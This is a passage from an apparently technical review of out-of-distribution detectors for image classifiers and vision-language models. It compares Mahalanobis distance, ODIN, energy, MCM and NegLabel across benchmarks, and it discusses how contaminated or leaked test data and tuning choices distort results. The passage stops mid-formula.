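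Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs and softmax on 14, but no detector beat another on all 16. On the CIFAR-100 networks, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 6.9 points higher than ODIN's when the out-of-distribution images were house numbers, but 3.2 points lower when they came from CIFAR-10.

With only a tenth of the training images, the result reversed, and Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on just 3 pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the spread matrix C, which takes many images to estimate. Results from their own simpler distance score, which averages squared distances to 20 images per class and needs no matrix, give this explanation some support. It beat Mahalanobis distance on 4 pairs with all the training data and on 10 with a tenth of it.

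The reversal was less complete than the count of wins suggests. Mahalanobis distance won only 3 of the 16 pairs, but its average AUROC over all 16 was 77.6%, almost the same as ODIN's 77.8%. Its wins included both pairs in which a network trained on CIFAR was tested on images of house numbers, where it led ODIN by 34 and nearly 30 points. With little training data, the better choice depended almost entirely on which unfamiliar inputs one expected.

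### Why confidence and distance fail in different places

Tajwar and colleagues also built two artificial datasets to show that such reversals can happen without chance variation in training. Each input is a point on a plane, and a linear classifier separates the two ID classes perfectly. One detector uses the classifier's top softmax probability and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point.

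In one dataset, three tight clusters lie along a diagonal. The two ID classes are centred at (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points are centred at (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary crosses the diagonal near (−6, −6), and confidence grows with distance from it. Along each axis, the ID centres are 4 units from the boundary and the OOD centre is 12.5. If the two logits differed by exactly those amounts, the top softmax probability would be 98.2% for a typical ID point and 99.9996% for a typical OOD point. The softmax detector therefore scores every OOD point as more ID-like than any ID point, so its AUROC is 0%. The distance detector has an AUROC of 100%, because the OOD cluster is about 12 units from the nearest training cluster.

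The other dataset is built from two circles of radius 2.5. One class has 9 points on a circle around (−5, −5), plus 6 stragglers near (−0.8, −0.8). The other class has 15 points on a circle around (8, 8). The OOD points lie around (0, 0), near the stragglers and closer to the boundary than any ID point, so softmax gets 100%, while distance to the nearest training point gets 32.5%. Neighbours on the 9-point circle are 1.7 units apart, so a test point there is at least 1.7 units from any training point. An OOD point at (0, 0) is only about 1.1 units from the middle of the stragglers, so it looks closer to the training data than that test point does.

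On the circle dataset, the detector reaches an AUROC of 100% if it instead averages the distances to the points in each class and takes the smaller average, because a few stray points barely affect an average. But averaging would fail if the OOD points sat at the centre of a circle of ID points with radius r. The average squared distance to the circle is r² from the centre and 2r² from a point on the circle, so the OOD points would look more ID-like than the ID points around them. Distance to the nearest training point would distinguish the two correctly, provided the training points were closely spaced around the circle.

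Examples like these prove that no such score is best for all data, but they don't show how often real datasets resemble each arrangement.

### More datasets and many more detectors

Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2021 evidence covered only three small in-distribution datasets and three existing detectors. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, adds ImageNet and many more methods, including some that change how the network is trained. They also found that no method consistently outperformed the others.

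A post-hoc detector's rank on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to its rank on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues ran 19 of these detectors on both datasets, and the correlation between the two sets of near-OOD rankings is 0.28. K-nearest neighbours ranked first on CIFAR-10 and fifteenth on ImageNet, while ASH ranked sixteenth on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet.

The network changed along with the data, from 18 layers to 50, but a third test suggests that the extra layers were not the main cause. ASH was 15.4 points behind k-nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 points ahead on the full ImageNet. On 200 of the ImageNet classes, again with an 18-layer ResNet, it was 0.8 points ahead, so most of the change came without added layers. The type of network also matters. ASH and ReAct were the top two detectors on the 50-layer ResNet but, as in Krumpl and colleagues' tests, did much worse on vision transformers.

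Zhang and colleagues believe there is no winner partly because researchers evaluate current methods inconsistently. That may be why inventors favoured such different designs, but it can't explain why the rankings still differ when one team tests every method under the same rules.

A few detectors do keep similar ranks across datasets. Temperature scaling ranked fourth on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, first for the 200 ImageNet classes and third for all 1,000. It is a safe choice, but it beat plain softmax by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

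### Medical images

CIFAR and ImageNet both consist of everyday photographs. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on three medical tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue slides, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The near-OOD data included other types of tumour, other kinds of operation, and brains with stroke damage or large growths.

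The table gives AUROC on near-OOD data. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last column is Gutbrod and colleagues' average over the three medical tasks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 88.0% | 76.0% | 53.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 76.5% | 48.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 71.1% | 71.6% |
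| ViM | 88.7% | 72.1% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 84.2% | 55.4% | 78.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 60.4% | 49.7% | 96.1% |

The many-layer Mahalanobis detector was no better than guessing on ImageNet but came first on the medical tasks. Across the 17 detectors in both studies, the rank correlation between ImageNet and medical results is −0.43. Seventeen detectors are too few to conclude that a good ImageNet rank predicts a poor medical one, but it didn't help in choosing a detector for these medical tasks.

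Gutbrod and colleagues warn against taking the 96.1% at face value. The many-layer detector fits its distance weights to validation images that include OOD examples from the same near-OOD collections as the test images. It also uses the network's early layers, which respond to simple properties such as colour and edges, so it easily detects a different scanner or stain. It was nearly perfect on a tumour type from another species, imaged with another scanner at another institution, but did much worse on one that differed from the ID slides only in the type of tumour. Without this detector, the rank correlation is −0.31, so the disagreement with ImageNet doesn't depend on it.

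Results also vary between the medical tasks. On brain scans, k-nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 97.7% and softmax 53.5%. On tissue slides, the figures were 61.6% and 55.9%. An average over "medical images" may therefore be a poor guide to results on a fourth medical task.

Softmax failed partly because the networks were sometimes more confident about unfamiliar pictures than familiar ones, as in the three-cluster example. The instrument classifier's top probability averaged 79% when it labelled ID pictures "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to pictures of robotic instruments from operations on pigs' kidneys.

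Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors do well here because medical images vary less than photographs and the classifiers have few classes, which may produce more compact feature clusters, but they leave the idea to future research. This explanation only partly fits the CIFAR-10 results. CIFAR-10 also has few classes, and k-nearest neighbours did well there, but Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax.

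### Apple leaves

Liu and colleagues found that replacing softmax with the energy score on CIFAR-10 cut FPR95 on house numbers by 13 points. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, made the same replacement on an 18-layer ResNet fine-tuned to tell healthy apple leaves from leaves with four diseases, using pictures of flowers, cars and textures as OOD data. FPR95 fell from 100% to 99.6% on flowers and 99.5% on cars, and rose from 94.2% to 95.6% on textures. Shah calls the energy score a meaningful improvement, but these results show almost no improvement.

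Distance between features worked far better than softmax on the same network. The distance to the five nearest training images separated leaves from flowers with an AUROC of 81%. The paper gives softmax's AUROC as 58% in one place and 41.5% in another. These two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, so Shah may have reversed the sign of the score in one calculation, but softmax was well behind either way. As with the medical images, the features carried information about unfamiliar inputs that the softmax score did not use.

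The strongest methods in the study trained on 1,600 extra pictures as examples of OOD data. Shah ranks energy fine-tuning first. It trains the network to give those pictures less ID-like energy scores, and it reached an AUROC of 94% to 95% on all three test sets. Adding a sixth class for OOD pictures scored higher, at 99.9% or more. Shah treats that method as an upper bound because it assumes labelled OOD data from the start of training, but both methods used the same 1,600 pictures, so which one is best depends on what counts as a fair comparison. The study reports no variation across seeds and didn't rank the same methods on ordinary photographs, so it can show only that particular gains failed to carry over.

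### Seventeen datasets without retraining

In all these comparisons, changing the ID data also meant training a new network, which introduces variation of its own. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, avoided this problem by using vision-language models. Such a model learns from captioned pictures to represent a picture and a matching text as similar lists of numbers. Given a list of class names, it compares a picture with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a heron", and chooses the closest. The same model can therefore classify birds, meals or satellite images without further training. Its logit for each class is the similarity between the picture and the phrase. ID data here means pictures that belong to one of the named classes.

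They ran seven detectors on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, with 17 ID datasets. Four are familiar: softmax, maximum logit, energy and Mahalanobis distance. Softmax multiplies the similarities by a large factor learned in training, and MCM is a variant without this factor. GL-MCM adds a similar score for separate patches of the picture. NegLabel compares the picture with thousands of extra words as well as the class names.

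This table shows FPR95 for six of the datasets. A detector that guessed at random would get 95%. The last two rows cover 16 datasets because De la Jara and colleagues left out one that shared images with its OOD data.

| ID data | Softmax | Max. logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68% | 75% | 97% | 61% | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 77% | 2% | 21% | 23% | 47% | 2% | 2% |
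| Satellite images | 98% | 61% | 22% | 98% | 88% | 0% | 38% |
| Quick line drawings | 97% | 40% | 16% | 97% | 96% | 0% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 68% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35% | 24% | 33% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Average | 63.7% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 52.4% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 96% | 89% |

Every detector exceeds 80% on at least one dataset. Most research on detection with these models uses ImageNet. Anyone choosing by ImageNet alone would have picked NegLabel and dismissed Mahalanobis distance, which has the lowest average of the seven. Mahalanobis distance does have some advantage, because it uses a sample of unlabelled ID pictures to locate the classes, while most of the others need only the class names.

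CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST have their own OOD collections, but the other 14 datasets share a pool assembled for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues did not remove pictures from this pool that might belong to an ID class, and they describe those tests as stress tests rather than strict tests of new classes. Some of the very high error rates may therefore include correct acceptances counted as mistakes. On the five datasets with purpose-built OOD data (the two CIFAR sets, MNIST, ImageNet and its 200-class subset), the error rate never exceeds 75% for maximum logit or 68% for GL-MCM, so the claim that every detector fails somewhere depends partly on the stress tests. Even without those tests, the best detector changes between datasets, with four different detectors ranking first across these five.

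### Changing only the model

De la Jara and colleagues then repeated the test with two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. They grouped six styles of drawing, painting and photograph into one dataset, leaving 13 datasets, and compared the five detectors that need only class names. The best detector depended on the model for 7 of the 13 datasets. Resampling the test images rarely changed which detector was best, so few of these differences are due to near-ties.

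Some of them make little difference, however. On the grouped drawings and paintings, keeping CLIP's best detector when switching to SigLIP2 would raise FPR95 by 0.6 points. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, keeping CLIP's best detector, softmax, when switching to PE-Core would raise it by 20 points, because softmax has an FPR95 of 32.5% with PE-Core and maximum logit has 12.4%.

The best detector on average changed less than the best detector on individual datasets. Maximum logit had the lowest average FPR95 of the five detectors on all three models, at 41% for CLIP, 31% for SigLIP2 and 27% for PE-Core. It would be a sensible default for someone with a new model and no test data, but another detector can do much better on a particular dataset. On ImageNet with CLIP, maximum logit missed 22 percentage points more of the OOD images than GL-MCM did.

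### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by separating two properties of the logits, level and sharpness. Level is the largest logit, which measures how well the picture fits its best class name in absolute terms. Sharpness is the largest logit minus the average logit, which measures how far the best name stands out from the rest.

Suppose one picture has logits of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 for three class names, and another has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Lowering every logit by 0.10 doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the top probability is 35.6% for both pictures. Sharpness is also the same, at 0.067. But the levels are 0.30 and 0.20, so the maximum logit can separate the two pictures. A third picture with logits of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.28 has the same level as the first but a sharpness of only 0.013, so softmax can separate those two but the maximum logit can't.

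De la Jara and colleagues prove that when the logits are close together, MCM is approximately

1/K + (largest logit − average logit)/K,

where K is the number of classes and the temperature is 1. For the first picture this gives 35.56%, against an exact value of 35.59%. MCM is therefore almost purely a measure of sharpness.

Under the same conditions, the energy score is approximately log K plus the average logit plus half the variance of the logits. The variance is tiny here, so the score mostly measures how well the picture fits the class names on average. In an ordinary classifier, where logits may differ by 10 or more, the largest logit dominates the energy score, so energy and maximum logit were almost indistinguishable on the ResNets that Szyc and colleagues trained. On ImageNet with CLIP, where the logits are much closer together, their FPR95 differs by 22 points.

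Level and sharpness explain several rows of the table. With bird species, pictures from other collections rarely match any bird name well, so level separates them from the bird pictures almost perfectly. The maximum logit misses 2% of them, while MCM, which discards level, misses 23%. With ImageNet, an unfamiliar picture often matches at least one of the 1,000 varied names moderately well, but it rarely matches one name much better than the rest. Sharpness is more useful there, and MCM beats the maximum logit by 14 points.

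Satellite images and line drawings look so unlike captioned photographs that no class name matches clearly better than the others, even for ID images. MCM then does worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 20% on satellite images when used with CLIP.

This explanation is partly post hoc, because the sorting of datasets into those that favour level and those that favour sharpness largely matches which detectors did well on them. Predicting the best detector on a new dataset before running any of them would be a stronger test. An experiment by De la Jara and colleagues comes closer to isolating a cause. They drew random subsets of the ImageNet classes and found that the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. Part of the detector ranking on ImageNet therefore comes from its number of classes, regardless of what the images show.

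### Why extra words help on ImageNet and hurt on MNIST

NegLabel uses a third kind of evidence. Its negative labels are about 10,000 words chosen from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, because they are unlike the class names. If a picture fits the negative labels better than it fits the class names, NegLabel treats it as OOD. A picture of an unfamiliar object often matches some negative label, so NegLabel catches inputs that a comparison between class names alone would miss.

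NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on MNIST. Although digits are very different from ImageNet's objects, 89.5% to 93.0% of the negative labels were the same as for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that WordNet covers the differences between ImageNet and its OOD data better than those between digits and other small images.

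CLIP classifies only 38% of MNIST images correctly, which probably adds to the problem. This means many digits fit their own class names poorly and may fit some unrelated word just as well. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the digits then accepts many OOD pictures too.

The OOD data may matter as much as the ID data. NegLabel beat MCM on all 14 ID datasets tested against the shared ImageNet pool, including satellite images and line drawings, and lost on the three that had their own OOD collections. Because the ID and OOD data changed together, we can't tell from this experiment whether NegLabel needs ID classes like ImageNet's or only OOD inputs that WordNet describes well. A test with MNIST as the ID data and the ImageNet pool as the OOD data would help separate these explanations.

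### A detector that combines the evidence

If datasets differ in whether level or sharpness is informative, a detector that checks both should be less sensitive to the dataset. De la Jara and colleagues built one, the Complementary Evidence Guard, which can be added to any existing detector. It computes the original score, a level score and a sharpness score, the last two of which include information from patches of the picture. It then converts each score to a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled ID pictures and keeps the lowest of the three, so one unusual value is enough to reject a picture. For example, a picture at the 60th percentile on the original score, the 70th on sharpness and the 2nd on level gets a final score of 2%.

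On the five datasets with purpose-built OOD data, the guard lowered average FPR95 for every detector tested. It fell from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM, from 38.1% to 28.8% for GL-MCM and from 68.0% to 32.1% for energy. The gap between the best and worst of the five detectors that need only class names shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the choice of starting detector mattered much less. The improvement was small where a detector was already strong, as with GL-MCM on ImageNet, where FPR95 fell from 53.1% to 52.7%.

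Taking the lowest of several scores would not help by itself. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced level and sharpness with random noise, MCM's average worsened to 54.1%. Entropy and variance, two other measures of how spread out the logits are, also made it worse. Adding level alone improved it to 32.0%, which fits the argument that level is what MCM lacks.

However, they had developed the guard on smaller samples from these same five datasets. The full test used more images, so it shows that the gains were not specific to the smaller samples. As they acknowledge, it can't show that the method works on a new kind of data.

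SigLIP2 and PE-Core provide a better test of the guard, because its settings were fixed before those models' OOD results were examined. With the guard, average FPR95 for MCM fell by 14.3 points on SigLIP2 and 8.6 on PE-Core. This average gives one third of the weight to MNIST, one third to the two ImageNet datasets together and one third to the two CIFAR datasets together. On PE-Core, MNIST improved by 28 points while the ImageNet and CIFAR averages each got about one point worse, so MNIST accounts for the entire gain. Across the five datasets and two models, the guard made MCM worse in 5 of 10 results. It also made the maximum logit's average FPR95 slightly worse on SigLIP2, raising it from 28.8% to 30.3%.

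After seeing these failures, De la Jara and colleagues designed a milder version that gives two thirds of the weight to the original score. They tried both versions on all 135 combinations of three detectors, nine vision-language models and the five datasets. The full guard lowered FPR95 by 5.7 points on average, but raised it in 55 combinations, once by 16 points. The milder version lowered it by 1.5 points on average and never raised it by more than about one point. Because they chose its weighting in response to earlier results, it still needs a test on data and models they didn't use to make that choice. They also ran a test of the full guard that they had fixed in advance, using two small sets of ImageNet classes as OOD data for each other. The guard clearly improved seven of eight detectors, but ImageNet was one of the datasets they had used to develop it.

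## How can the choice of test data produce a result that does not carry over?

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that the test data are sound. De la Jara and colleagues left one dataset out of an average because it shared images with its OOD data, but few flaws in test data are that easy to spot. A flawed test can give the same misleading result with every seed and network, so repeating the experiment doesn't expose the flaw.

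### Familiar objects in the OOD images

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many ordinary things that photographs containing none of them are hard to find. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD test sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as OOD only if no object from an ImageNet class appeared in it, even in the background. By that standard, more than half of the images in three of the test sets were not OOD.

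Some of these images belong to a class that ImageNet also has under another name. The Places test set includes hayfields, for example, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Others happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class, as in a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it.

A short formula shows what this does to FPR95. Let p be the share of test images that contain ID objects, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly OOD images that it accepts. The measured FPR95 is then

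pa + (1 − p)f = f + p(a − f).

If a fraction p of the supposedly unfamiliar test images are actually familiar, this contamination raises the measured FPR95 by p(a − f), where a and f are the fractions of familiar and unfamiliar test images that the detector accepts. The increase is largest for the detectors that best separate the two groups. Suppose p is 60%. A detector that accepts 90% of the familiar images and 20% of the unfamiliar ones has a measured FPR95 of 62%. A detector that accepts 60% and 30% is worse on both counts, but its measured FPR95 is lower, at 48%.

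Bitterwolf and colleagues give examples of this with softmax scoring. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges behind the flying fox, which the test counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counts as a success. Removing the contaminated images from the Species test set lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points with softmax and 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning therefore shifted the comparison by about 7 points in favour of Mahalanobis distance on both sets.

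*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on the uncleaned test sets using EVA02-L, a much more accurate vision transformer. The table shows the detectors' lowest FPR95 on six of these sets next to the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured.

| Test set | Images with an ImageNet object | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
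| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |

A perfect detector that accepted 95% of familiar images would have a measured FPR95 of about 57% on Places. The best real detector scored 25.3%, so it must have rejected more than half of the images that contain an ImageNet object. Across the 11 test sets that appear in both papers, the rank correlation between contamination and lowest FPR95 is 0.71, so the sets that look hardest tend to be the most contaminated. Part of this correlation may reflect real difficulty, because classes that resemble ImageNet's are both harder to detect and harder to keep free of ImageNet objects.

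Whether an object in the background should count depends on what the detector is for. Someone who sorts photographs by their main subject may well want the flying fox rejected. Zhang and colleagues' definition arguably supports that choice, because it is based on the picture's true class. Treating a hayfield as out-of-distribution is more clearly a mistake.

The choice of test data mainly threatens construct validity. One detector may reject more images from the Places dataset than another without being better at recognising unfamiliar things.

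Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and discarded doubtful cases, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of what to look for. Zhang and colleagues now use NINCO as one of two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. The other is SSB-hard, so a detector may still raise its near-OOD average partly by rejecting familiar objects.

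Clean test images can still be unrepresentative. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose varied and difficult classes. Their best detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, but did well on many other classes. They also tested simple artificial images. On a pre-trained ConvNeXt, another type of image network, Mahalanobis distance did well on NINCO but accepted every plain black, white or grey image. A camera fault could produce such images, and averaging results over photographs would not have revealed the problem.

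The opposite error also occurs, because some of ImageNet's own test images belong to no ImageNet class. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 and could not assign 2,597 of them to a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked trained annotators to examine these images, and the annotators identified 655 as specific things outside the 1,000 classes. These 655 images make a very hard new OOD test set. The lowest FPR95 for EVA02-L was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. But ImageNet's original labellers had accepted every one of these images as a member of some class. The images are therefore unusually easy to mistake for members of ImageNet classes, and the 65% is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar inputs in general.

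### One class held out as the anomaly

Some researchers treat one class of a dataset as anomalous instead of importing images from elsewhere. All the images then come from the same collection, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different camera or file format. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (*Testing the Test*, 2026) studied this design for detectors that use no labels. They pooled nine of a dataset's ten classes as "normal", used the tenth as the anomaly, and repeated this for every class.

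The detectors were k-nearest neighbours, local outlier factor and isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. Each ran on either raw pixels or short codes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes). The table's last column gives the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 50%, averaged over the three detectors.

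| Data | Class leakage | Classes below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, codes | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, codes | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette, codes | 0.84 | 50% |

AUROC can fall below 50% because the nine pooled classes vary widely, and many normal images lie far from any other image. Suppose every held-out image is at distance 2 from its nearest training image, while a quarter of the new normal images are at distance 1 and the rest are at distance 3. The detector then correctly orders only a quarter of the pairs of held-out and normal images, so its AUROC is 25%.

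Reversing the score would raise that 25% to 75%, but it would also lower another class from 75% to 25%. Users don't know in advance which kind of anomaly they will encounter, so they can't tell which direction to choose.

Ascárate and colleagues propose a diagnostic called class leakage. They find each image's nearest neighbours, calculate the share that belong to other classes, and average this share over all images. The calculation needs labels but no training. If ten equally large classes were completely mixed, leakage would be about 0.9, so the classes of CIFAR-10 are not far from completely mixed in either representation.

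The evidence for this diagnostic is limited. The six rows fall into two groups, one with leakage near 0.24 and one near 0.8, with nothing in between. Within Fashion-MNIST, the codes have slightly lower leakage than the pixels but far more inverted classes. Leakage seems to distinguish well-separated classes from heavily mixed ones, but it may not predict much beyond that. The results don't rule out using class splits to test detectors built on a trained classifier, since training with labels tends to separate the known classes.

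Ascárate and colleagues recommend reporting leakage and the instability of the score's direction alongside AUROC. When leakage is high, the test mostly measures how a dataset's classes overlap, which is a failure of construct validity. External validity also suffers, because success with one held-out class is little evidence of success with another.

### A held-out class left in the fitting data

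A detector can also fail on a supposedly held-out class because that class was in the training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this with a detector for scanned documents that switches off parts of a document-reading network and measures how the features respond. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 32.6%. However, the network had been trained on memos, and they were also among the examples used to define "normal" for the detector, so it was right to treat them as familiar.

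Balachandran then removed the memos and trained the network again. These are the average AUROCs over five seeds:

| Method | Memos left in | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching-off detector | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier given the labels | 100% | 98.5% |

Removing the memos changed both the network and the fitting data. To find out which mattered, Balachandran kept four image networks fixed and changed only whether the detector's fitting data included a particular class. The better of Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 25% to 78% with the class in the fitting data and 81% to 100% without it, so the fitting data alone can cause the failure.

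The last row of the memo table suggested a warning sign of a leak. A linear classifier given the memo labels separates memos from other documents perfectly because the network was trained to recognise them, but a detector that has learned to treat memos as normal does badly. Balachandran therefore flags a test as suspect if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the better of the two distance-based detectors is below 65%. This rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and 1 of 32 clean tests. Both missed leaks involved CIFAR-10's cats, on two different networks. The false alarm involved a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a pair that is difficult even without a leak.

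These 52 tests all used the same four networks, so they amount to far fewer than 52 independent checks. When applied to the network's ordinary features, the rule flagged the original memo leak with only two of five seeds. Comparing results with and without the suspect class in the fitting data was more reliable. In an audit of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, the rule flagged only the same difficult CIFAR pair, so this leak is probably rare when the OOD data come from a different dataset.

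Ascárate and colleagues' leakage measure can't detect these leaks. When Balachandran applied it to the 52 tests, it separated tests with leaks from clean ones with an AUROC of 52%, close to guessing. The leaked classes formed compact groups, so their images' nearest neighbours were mostly of the same class. Removing a class from the fitting data fixes a leak but doesn't reduce overlap with the normal classes. In the CIFAR-10 class splits, the detector was not fitted on the held-out class, but that class's images still lay among the normal ones.

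A leak threatens internal validity, because it can make a conclusion wrong even for the original experiment. We can't conclude from the 32.6% that the detector fails to recognise unseen memos, because the memos in that experiment had leaked into the training data.

### Tuning on the outliers used in the test

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from each OOD test set, but they also tried tuning it on one OOD dataset and testing it on others. With a CIFAR-10 network, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results because they led to the same size of pixel shift. The seventh, cropped photographs of scenes, led to no shift, and ODIN then missed 14.9% of shrunken ImageNet pictures, compared with 7.5% when tuned on any of the other six.

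Softmax missed 40.7% of the same pictures, and ODIN beat it on both networks in this check for every combination of tuning and test set. ODIN therefore still did better than softmax when it was tuned on one source and tested on another, though its error rate could double. But the seven sets covered a narrow range, since five contained cropped or shrunken photographs and the other two were random noise.

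Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, noticed another flaw in the published cropped pictures, a black frame two pixels wide. On cropped ImageNet pictures, with a network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN's AUROC was 4.3 points higher than that of Mahalanobis distance with the frames and 0.7 points lower without them.

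Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a stricter protocol with three datasets. The first supplies the ID data, the second supplies outliers for choosing the detector's settings and threshold, and the third supplies different outliers for the test. They tested each method on all 308 compatible combinations of their datasets, with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

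A network trained only to tell the first two datasets apart was almost perfect on new images from those two, but its average accuracy was 68% on outliers from a third dataset. Methods with more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers generally lost more accuracy. ODIN was the best method on the more complex images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

Accuracy can fall because the score is poor or because the threshold no longer suits the new outliers. Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the protocol with AUROC, which needs no threshold, and results for ODIN and Mahalanobis distance still varied widely with the tuning set. For Mahalanobis distance, handwritten digits were among the best tuning data for detecting pictures of clothing, while photographs of scenes were among the best for detecting shrunken ImageNet pictures. They were promoting a method with no settings to tune this way,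 which gives it an advantage under this protocol. They also compared versions of the method's design on shrunken ImageNet pictures, one of their test sets, and design choices can be tuned to a test set just as settings can.

Current benchmarks keep the tuning and test images apart, but often take them from the same source. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues tune on images held out from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the three far-OOD test sets. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also requires the OOD classes used for tuning to differ from the test classes, and describes its evaluation as strictly unbiased. Using different classes is an improvement, but images from one collection may still share a style or have been processed in the same way.

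Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tune detectors using only the original network's training data. They leave out some classes, train a new network on the rest, and look for detector settings that separate the left-out classes from the others. They repeat this with different classes left out, find the settings that work best on average, and apply them to the original network. The table compares AUROC on ImageNet after tuning with the benchmark's tuning images and after tuning with left-out classes. ReAct, VRA and PLF all reshape a network's activations, with one, three and seven settings respectively.

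| Detector | Near, benchmark | Near, left-out | Far, benchmark | Far, left-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 78.2% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 71.5% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| VRA | 77.8% | 75.3% | 94.9% | 91.9% |
| PLF | 76.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% | 91.9% |

Mondal and colleagues call the two approaches generally comparable, but across this table and the same comparison on 200 ImageNet classes, tuning on left-out classes gave lower far-OOD results than tuning on the benchmark's images in all ten cases, and slightly higher near-OOD results in eight. This is probably because each approach works better on outliers like those used for tuning. Left-out ImageNet classes resemble near-OOD data, while the benchmark's tuning images come from a far-OOD source.

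The choice of tuning data can also change how methods rank. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, PLF came ahead of VRA, and VRA ahead of ReAct, when the methods were tuned on the benchmark's tuning images. Tuning on left-out classes instead reversed the order, though all three were then within a point of one another.

NegLabel, which compares a picture with a list of extra words, can perform much better when the list draws on advance knowledge of the outliers. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried different lists with eight vision-language models on their 655 images. Average FPR95 was 74.6% with words from WordNet and 58.6% when a language model suggested close relatives of each ImageNet class. It fell to 13.8% when they supplied the correct names of the OOD objects in the test. They present that last figure as a limit, since nobody would have such a list in practice.

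Tuning only one of the competing detectors on outliers like those in the test set threatens the comparison's internal validity. If all of them are tuned on such outliers, the comparison may be fair, but its external validity is limited because the result applies only to people who already have examples of the outliers they will encounter.

### Test sets with as many outliers as normal inputs

Experimenters often use equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, or weight the two groups equally. OOD inputs are usually much rarer in practice, which changes how much a user can trust an alarm.

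Suppose a detector rejects 70% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. In a test with 5,000 of each, it raises 3,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 93% of its alarms are right. Now suppose only one input in a hundred is OOD. Among 10,000 inputs there are 100 OOD inputs, of which the detector rejects 70, and 9,900 ID inputs, of which it rejects 495. Only 70 of its 565 alarms are right, or about 12%. In general, if r is the share of OOD inputs the detector rejects, q the share of ID inputs it rejects and π the share of all inputs that are OOD, the share of alarms that are right is

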